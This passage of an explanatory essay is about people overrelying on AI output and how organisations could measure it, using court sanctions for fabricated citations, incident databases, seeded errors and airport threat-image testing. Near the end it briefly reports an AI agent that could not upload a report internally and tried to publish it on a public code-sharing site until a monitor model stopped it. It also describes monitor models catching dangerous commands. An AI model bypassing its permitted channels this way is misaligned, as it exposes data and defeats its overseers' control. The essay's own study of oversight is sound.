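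Opposing lawyers pointed out the errors on January 27, and he filed a corrected brief the next day. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept inaccurate descriptions of the same cases. By then he could not have thought that the stakes were low or that errors were unlikely, so the remaining inaccuracies may point to habit. But a correction filed one day after a public embarrassment could equally reflect haste, or reluctance to admit how much of the argument was wrong.

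The opposing lawyers also reported similar problems in his side's summary judgment briefs, which ask a court to decide issues without a trial. If they were right and those briefs came first, the January brief had a precursor, but it was another important court filing rather than a small task. Brinsa reports that the court made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction his firm.

### A citation that needed formatting

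The citation error in *Concord v. Anthropic* began with a task that looked trivial, formatting a reference. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and in April 2025 one of the company's data scientists submitted evidence that cited an academic article with the wrong title and authors. A Latham & Watkins lawyer representing Anthropic told the court that the article was real. A colleague had found it through a web search, and the lawyer had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

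The lawyer had asked AI only to arrange details that were already available, not to find or judge evidence. Few legal tasks have lower stakes, but the mistake still led the judge to strike a paragraph of the evidence. This fits the misjudged-stakes reading because the error occurred in the minor task itself.

The firm checked the citations by hand but missed the false title and authors, so this was not a simple shortcut. A log of completed checks would not have revealed the error. Pfefferkorn's analysis excludes the case because Charlotin's database lists it under experts, not lawyers.

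None of these lawyers told a court that they had earlier used AI output without checking it on a less important task. Some may have taken such shortcuts, but judges rarely ask, and lawyers facing sanctions have good reason to describe a failure as isolated. In the Delaware case, Will demanded a timeline of how AI had entered the brief, a description of the citation checks and the firm's policies. She did not ask how the lawyer had used AI for emails or meeting notes, which had no bearing on the sanction.

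### Incident databases

Other collections cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm or near harm involving AI, and anyone can submit one. Incident 960, for example, concerns lawyers who cited invented cases in a lawsuit against Walmart. The summary includes their names, their combined fine of $5,000, and the judge's removal of one of them from the case.

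The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. It also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC, an independent project, collects incidents and controversies largely from media coverage.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to count cases of overreliance between 2015 and 2025. They gave three AI models the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents. They told the models to include cases in which people failed to verify AI output, stopped paying attention, or let AI decide alone when the decision needed human judgment. Scams, deepfakes and technical failures that did not involve human oversight were excluded. An incident counted only if all three models classified it as overreliance, which they did for 147 incidents, or 11%.

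One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Of the 37 incidents that the models had labeled as overreliance, the researcher confirmed 26. Of the other 63, the researcher classified 11 as overreliance.

If the same proportions held across the whole database, the true number would be about 310, more than twice the reported count. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, only one person classified the incidents, and the numbers don't match the researchers' description of the sample, which was supposed to contain 50 incidents with each label. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but say that stronger claims would need more validation.

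Missing incidents are a larger problem than mislabeled ones. Charlotin had collected 712 court decisions by the end of 2025, almost five times the 147 overreliance incidents of every type. Most fabricated citations evidently never became separate entries in the AI Incident Database. Lapses in ordinary offices must be even less likely to appear, because they don't lead to court decisions or reach journalists. A rise in the yearly count could mean that people are checking less, that more people are using AI, or that journalists find the subject more interesting.

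### Near misses

These databases would not include the consulting employee's unread summaries or near misses, such as an invented case that a paralegal finds the night before a filing. Near misses are probably common, since most lawyers in one of the surveys described earlier had needed to correct AI output. They are also useful because they show which checks still work and how close an error came to getting through.

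Aviation has collected reports of such events since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots do not report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

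| Collection | How an event gets in | Near misses | Earlier conduct | Amount of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | A court discusses hallucinated material | Missing if someone caught the error before filing | Only if the court's decision mentions it | Unknown |
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a public report | Allowed, but seldom public | Only if a report mentions it | Unknown |
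| OECD monitor | The news media cover it | Hazards count if the media cover them | Only if the coverage mentions it | Unknown |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A pilot or other aviation worker reports it in confidence | The main purpose | Whatever the person chooses to describe | Aviation authorities count flights separately |

No scheme appears to offer the same bargain to people who use AI at work. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, lets companies share anonymized reports of AI incidents, but mainly to help them defend AI systems against attacks. MITRE cannot protect an employee from discipline. A lawyer who told a regulator about an invented citation that never reached a court would gain nothing and might prompt an investigation.

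Copying the aviation scheme would fill only part of the gap. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often something happens. More reports may only mean that people are more willing to send them. NASA also removes names to keep the reports confidential, so researchers cannot use them to find out whether a pilot who skipped a minor check later had a serious failure.

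Near-miss reports about AI would have the same limitation. But they could show that people often accept invented citations from colleagues they trust, or that asking AI to format citations introduces false titles. Firms could act on these findings without knowing who was involved.

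## How an organisation could monitor routine AI use

Serious failures are usually too rare for an organization to learn much from counting them. Suppose the consulting firm wants to know whether its rate of serious failures has doubled, from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 AI-assisted documents. It counts failures in one period and again in a later one. The number of documents it needs in each period is about

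n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the firm is willing to be wrong. If it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

| What the firm counts | Earlier rate | Later rate | Items needed in each period | Time at 200 items a week |
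|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 | Over two years |
| Skipped checks | 20% | 30% | About 290 | A week and a half |

The firm could confirm the rise in skipped checks within three weeks, but confirming that failures had doubled would take four and a half years and about 70 failures.

The comparison slightly favours skipped checks, because a jump of ten percentage points is easy to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 items in each period. The formula also treats every item as independent. If a few people write most of the summaries, and each reads either nearly all of them or nearly none, 290 summaries contain less information than the formula assumes.

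Getting data quickly is also of little use if skipped checks are unrelated to serious failures. The firm can't assume a fixed number of shortcuts for every failure, as safety managers did with Heinrich's ratio. It has to choose a measure, collect the data, and test whether the measure predicts serious failures.

### Sources opened, time spent and edits made

Most employers who track AI use measure how much people use it. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, reports that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts someone as an active user after one deliberate action in 28 days. A related Microsoft method classes people as "power" users if they used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks and averaged 15 or more actions a week. A consultant who files 15 AI summaries a week unread could qualify as a power user, because the method doesn't measure whether people read the output.

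To see whether employees check AI output, the firm could start by logging which sources they open. If the AI tool links each statement in a summary to the meeting transcript, software can record which links employees follow. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking these clicks, and suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may indicate overreliance even when other measures look fine. But the log would miss employees who compare the summary with handwritten notes, which is the check the consulting firm asked for. It would also count someone who opens the transcript without reading it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification for this reason. The click rate can also fall because checking has become easier, for instance if a new version of the tool quotes the transcript in the summary.

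As with Claude Code's permission requests, the time between opening a document and approving it is most useful when it is very short. Software easily misclassifies longer times. The browser extension that Liu and colleagues used to record behavior counted three seconds without action as idleness, but someone reading closely may go much longer without touching the mouse. Times also fall as people get used to a document's layout, and sensible workers spend less time checking a tool as it becomes more accurate.

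A firm can easily log edits if it keeps both the AI's draft and the final version. Researchers often measure these edits by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, it is a common measure of how clinicians use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes similar measures of how far AI suggestions shape a finished text. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who let few falsehoods through often changed text after pasting it.

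The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance, though. Correcting a delivery date from July to June replaces two characters, which is 0.1% of a 2,000-character summary. Rewriting the opening sentence to sound friendlier could change 5% without correcting anything. An accurate draft needs no edits, so the firm has to know how often drafts are wrong before it can interpret a low edit rate. If one draft in ten contains an error and an employee changes one in 100, she is missing most of the errors.

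Some drafts can be expected to need many edits. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who stopped editing notes of that quality would clearly be overrelying on them, but a consultant who stops editing accurate meeting summaries may only have noticed that they are accurate.

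*Offloading Score* (2026) reconstructs a person's workflow from keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, then estimates what fraction of the steps the AI tool saved. In a user study, this score reflected the effect of time pressure on reliance better than existing measures did. However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean overreliance, because a person can hand over a lot of work and check all of it. Recording screenshots is also far more intrusive than recording whether someone opened a file.

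All of these measures at least reflect checking more directly than the wording of people's comments does. Yu and colleagues studied code reviewers and found that the wording of their comments gave no early warning.

### Re-checks and seeded errors

In a random re-check, a colleague properly checks a sample of approved documents. The firm can then estimate how many errors get through, which it cannot do from the logs. The sample has to be random because managers who re-check only suspicious-looking documents learn nothing about the rest.

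Re-checks need a fairly large sample when errors are rare. If 2% of approved summaries contain an error, a colleague who re-checks 100 of them will find two on average, but there is a 13% chance that the sample has none. A clean result also doesn't show that the employee read the summaries, because accurate ones pass either way. The colleague may also miss errors if he is no more careful than she was.

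Seeded errors avoid some of these problems because the firm knows what is wrong and where. It can give an employee a market analysis with one false figure and record whether she catches it. If she misses it, she may have skipped the check or read the analysis badly, and either matters to the client. The firm must keep a list of every seeded error and correct each document before it leaves the firm.

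The choice of errors affects what the result means. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put 100 errors into ten published psychology papers to see whether AI systems would find them. They found that making good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, for example, they deleted the sentence explaining how the main measurement was calculated. Omissions matter in office work too, and the review of clinical notes reports that people may find them particularly hard to spot.

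Scoring employees only on the planted errors they catch can reward indiscriminate suspicion. If an employee receives 20 documents, four with planted errors, and sends all 20 back for correction, she catches every error but wastes her colleagues' time on 16 sound documents. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The firm should also plant some errors late in the day or after a long run of routine approvals, since the Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

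### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used a version of this method for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or other threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener checking the X-ray should flag the bag, and then learns that the threat was a test. According to *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the TSA has tens of thousands of these images and regularly adds new ones.

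*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that TSA managers must review each screener's results every month. Anyone who falls below a target must take remedial training. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall short must also pass an image test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These rates are high for a tedious job, but some of the tests may have been easy to recognize. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images and, after adjusting for how the sample was chosen, found that 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, the threat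 seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

A screener who learns to spot poorly made test images could score well without getting better at finding real guns. The consulting firm would have the same problem if its planted errors were too easy to spot, such as a figure in a different font or a market share of 140%.

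Undercover tests have had much worse results. In 2017, International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reported an unnamed source's claim that American checkpoints had failed about 80% of the time. The official results are secret. Roth, then inspector general of the department that runs the TSA, had earlier told senators that undercover tests found failures in technology, procedures and human judgment. A planted image tests only whether a screener recognizes a threat on the screen, so the two rates can both be accurate. Likewise, an employee may catch every planted figure, but the firm may still send out bad analyses if someone pastes in an old table after the final check.

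The TSA's undercover tests also gave inflated results when local staff ran them. Airports conducted about 6,500 tests a year in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. The TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. The gap narrowed over the next six months, which the TSA attributed to better communication with local managers. A manager who plants errors in her own team's work would face the same problem once one team member warned the others.

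Even a mandatory scheme can produce incomplete data. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports submitted no planted-image results to the national database. The TSA blamed some of the gaps on new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, and it had no process for identifying airports that failed to report. It also did not look for national trends in the results it had. GAO recommended that the TSA enforce reporting, and the agency issued new procedures in October 2016.

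Planting threats may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one and told them afterward where it was.

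In a later experiment, students looked for both T and O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained that letter. Another experiment suggested that the extra displays helped because students came to think targets were common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement. Seeded errors would similarly raise the employee's estimate of how often the AI is wrong (p in the checking rule), giving her more reason to check.

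These results come from simple displays of letters, and errors in a market analysis are much more varied. But if the results carry over, a firm that plants wrong dates will help its staff find wrong dates but do little to help them find invented sources. The firm will also overestimate how well its staff will check once it stops planting errors.

### Setting an alarm

Skipped checks will vary from week to week even if nobody's behavior has changed. A control chart is a graph that helps to separate this ordinary variation from a real increase. The firm plots the weekly rate and investigates when it goes above

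upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is now the usual share of skipped checks and n is the number of items in a week. With 200 items and a usual rate of 20%, the limit is 28.5%. The firm would expect about 40 skipped checks a week and investigate if there were 57 or more.

If nothing has changed, chance alone will set off this alarm in two or three weeks out of 1,000. If the true rate rises to 30%, the alarm will go off in about 70% of weeks. A smaller rise, to 25%, will set it off in about one week out of seven, so the firm might not notice for a couple of months.

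For a team with 20 items a week, the upper limit is 46.8%, which is too high to be much use, so the team should combine about ten weeks of data. Charts for individual employees would be even noisier. Young cites an analysis in which 57% of people who used AI at work spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week.

The firm should also keep the usual rate fixed. Suppose it recalculates the rate every quarter while skipped checks rise from 20% to 23%, 26% and then 29%. The limit rises from 28.5% to 31.9% and then 35.3%, so the average never crosses it, even though 29% is above the original limit. NASA came to accept more O-ring damage in much the same way.

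An alarm shows that a team is skipping more checks, but the firm wants to know which teams would let a serious error through. Suppose ten of 100 teams would, and the alarm flags 70% of those ten and 15% of the other 90.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax teams | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Other teams | 13.5 | 76.5 | 90 |
| All teams | 20.5 | 79.5 | 100 |

Only about one in three flagged teams is lax. Most of the wrongly flagged teams are skipping more checks, but that may be sensible because their AI tool has improved or they are reading the important documents more closely. If only two of the 100 teams were lax, about one in 12 flagged teams would be lax.

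The alarm is still informative, because a flagged team is about nine times as likely to be lax as an unflagged one. That would justify a closer look, such as planting errors in the high-stakes work of the 20 or so flagged teams. If this second test catches 80% of the lax teams and wrongly fails 10% of the others, about seven teams will fail it, five or six of them lax. The two steps together will miss the other four or five of the original ten lax teams.

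### A test of the prediction claim

The 70% and 15% in that example are invented, and no organization appears to know its real figures. A firm could estimate them over two quarters. In the first, it would record what share of low-stakes checks each employee skipped, and plant errors in some high-stakes documents to see how many she caught. In the second, it would plant new errors in high-stakes documents and compare the results with the earlier shortcuts. A simple statistical model would be

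log odds of catching an error in the second quarter = a + b × (share of low-stakes checks skipped in the first) + c × (share of high-stakes errors caught in the first) + d × (workload)

If b is clearly negative, people who skipped more small checks went on to do worse at high-stakes work than equally busy colleagues who had started out just as good at it.

The adjustment for earlier high-stakes performance matters because some people may be careless in all their work. Suppose an employee doesn't read her summaries and, in the winter, also misses half the errors in client analyses. The firm can predict from those analyses alone that she will miss errors in the spring.

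The firm should still report the result without adjusting for first-quarter scores. If shortcuts predict failures only because the same people are careless everywhere, unread summaries wouldn't give advance notice of a decline, but they would remain an easy way to find those people when nobody has planted errors in their important work. The firm should be cautious if the adjusted effect is small. With only a few planted errors per person, the first-quarter score is a rough measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between careful and careless people. The remaining difference could look like an effect of shortcuts.

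By the earlier formula, a firm would need about 290 documents in each group, or 580 in total, to distinguish people who catch 70% of errors from people who catch 80%. If each employee receives four documents, the test requires 145 employees. Each person's results tend to be similar, so the real number would be higher, perhaps 190 employees. A firm with 100 employees would have to run the test for longer or join with another firm.

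Managers should not see the first-quarter results until the test is over. If they retrain everyone who skipped summaries and the training works, those people will do well in the second quarter, and the shortcuts will seem to have predicted nothing. The firm also needs to choose its measure and threshold in advance. If it tries all the measures described above with several thresholds each, one will probably seem to work by chance. It should also keep track of people who leave or change jobs, since those who had a bad first quarter may be more likely to do so.

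Inspections of medical device factories offer a precedent. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, by Ball, Siemsen and Shah, linked US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspection results to later product recalls over seven years. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Poor inspection results reliably predicted recalls, but became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of that factory.

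This supports the general idea that routine findings can warn of serious failures. It is weaker evidence that low-stakes shortcuts can, because inspectors examine the processes that make the devices, while an unread meeting summary has no part in producing a market analysis. The study also suggests that a measurement can stop being predictive when the people taking it get to know the people they measure, so the firm would need to repeat its test periodically.

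A positive result would not show that reading more summaries makes people better at checking analyses. That would take the randomized comparison described earlier.

### Gaming, privacy, blame and wasted checks

Staff will change their behavior once they know what the firm counts. If managers praise teams that open every summary, people will open every summary and some will read none. The firm can guard against this by using the easy measures only to decide where to look, and using re-checks and planted errors, which are harder to fake, to judge how well staff check AI output. If staff open a larger share of summaries but don't catch a larger share of planted errors, the firm has probably taught them only to open summaries. Someone outside the team should plant the errors, given what happened at the 40 airports.

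Publishing each team's skipped checks could also increase skipping if people copy what they see, as the workers in Biswas's simulation did. The firm loses nothing by announcing the errors people caught instead.

Monitoring can easily become surveillance. Young proposes measuring only teams and other groups above a minimum size, partly because staff who expect an individual score will stop producing honest data. The firm can also log that someone opened a document without recording what she read or typed. But team averages don't show whether a few people skip everything or everyone skips a little, and testing whether low-stakes shortcuts predict overreliance requires individual records. The firm should therefore run that test as a separate study with a fixed end date, give the records to an outside researcher, and let managers see only the totals.

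People who fear punishment may hide mistakes or perform badly when tested. TSA officers complained that parts of their annual certification test caused needless anxiety that affected their performance. An officer who fails a part two or three times can lose the job. In 2015 the TSA spread the test over the year and allowed up to two practice runs on the practical parts. Pass rates rose, though this may mean only that the test had become easier. At the consulting firm, managers could tell staff beforehand that some documents will contain planted errors, explain each missed error soon afterward, and promise not to discipline anyone for missing one. The announcement may make people read more carefully, as the letter experiments suggest.

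The most expensive side effect of monitoring may be unnecessary checking. Suppose the AI tool now makes an error in 1% of meeting summaries. Reading all 200 summaries each week, at $5 each, costs the firm $1,000 and prevents at most two $50 errors. If managers treat every unread summary as misconduct, the firm will spend about $900 a week more than it saves, or $47,000 a year. That could still be worthwhile if reading summaries keeps staff in practice and so prevents one $50,000 failure a year, but nobody has shown that it does.

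The firm could instead drop the requirement and re-check 20 random summaries a week, for $100, to find out if the tool gets worse. Leaving a summary unread would no longer be a shortcut, so the firm would have to watch for people skipping checks it still wants done, such as looking up the sources in a client report.

### Responding to an alarm

The manager should first find out why checks have fallen. She can ask whether the tool has changed, whether the workload has risen, and whether the missing checks were worth doing. If the team has only stopped reading accurate summaries, the best response may be to change the rule.

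If people misjudged which documents matter, the firm can label the important ones, but general reminders are unlikely to be enough. Blanchard and colleagues report that a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. More specific advice looks promising. In one study they reviewed, people doing three kinds of task checked errors better and relied on AI more appropriately after reading a description of where it tended to fail. A label such as "the tool often confuses delivery dates" is therefore more likely to help than "this document is important".

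Firms can also make AI answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited its sources, probably because sources made the answers easier to verify. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Slowing people down has not worked well in experiments. Becker and colleagues review studies in which researchers forced people to wait before answering, or showed them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Neither stopped people from missing rare targets. Having two people search the same image helped in one study but not in another, and it can double the cost. At the consulting firm, a five-second delay on the "accept" button would probably annoy the careful readers, and the others would probably spend the delay on something other than reading.

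The strongest evidence is for automating checks that software can do well. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, a second AI model blocked 937 of the 1,053 that the human testers saw, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943. The model also did equally well late in a session.

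This was an easy case for automation, because each command was clearly dangerous and Anthropic had built the model to block such commands. In a harder test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The model missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. At the consulting firm, software could compare every figure in a market analysis with its source database, which would have caught the wrong figure in September if the database was correct. It would help less with a bad argument built on accurate figures. Automatic checks also leave the firm with less evidence of how carefully people check, so it should keep planting errors in the work that still needs a human reader.

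Rotating reviewers makes sense when a reviewer has become too familiar with the work or the people. In the study of medical device factories, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a factory than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found. The researchers estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate comes from past records, and factories that get repeated visits from one investigator may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

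Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a similar pattern in Florida restaurants. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had inspected it before. They ruled out two explanations for the gap, that restaurants had won over their regular inspectors and that it came from the way inspectors were rotated.

At the consulting firm, two colleagues could swap some of their re-checks each quarter, with the first check left to someone who knows the client. A newcomer may notice mistakes that a regular reviewer has stopped seeing, but won't know what the client said in May.

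If the cause is too much work, none of these measures will help for long, and the manager's best option is to reduce the load or decide openly which checks to drop.

### Who publishes such monitoring

Anthropic appears to have published the most relevant data of any AI laboratory, in its figures on Claude Code approvals and its test with planted commands. It also describes three cases inside the company in which the second AI model stopped an Anthropic agent from taking a harmful action. In one, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

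These figures come close to the monitoring described here, but they don't show whether low-stakes shortcuts predict overreliance. Anthropic has not reported whether people who approve routine commands without reading them later miss serious problems more often, although it may have the records to find out for users who have agreed to let it analyze their data.

Anthropic's customers have published less. Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission requests, found that the second AI model blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. That figure measures the agent's behavior but not how the engineers checked its work.

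Manji's account of Bashi AI is more candid about lapses in human review, but it covers one small company over a few months. The TSA has the longest record of planted errors but keeps its scores secret for security reasons. No employer appears to have published records of both the shortcuts staff take on routine AI work and how the same staff later perform on work that matters.
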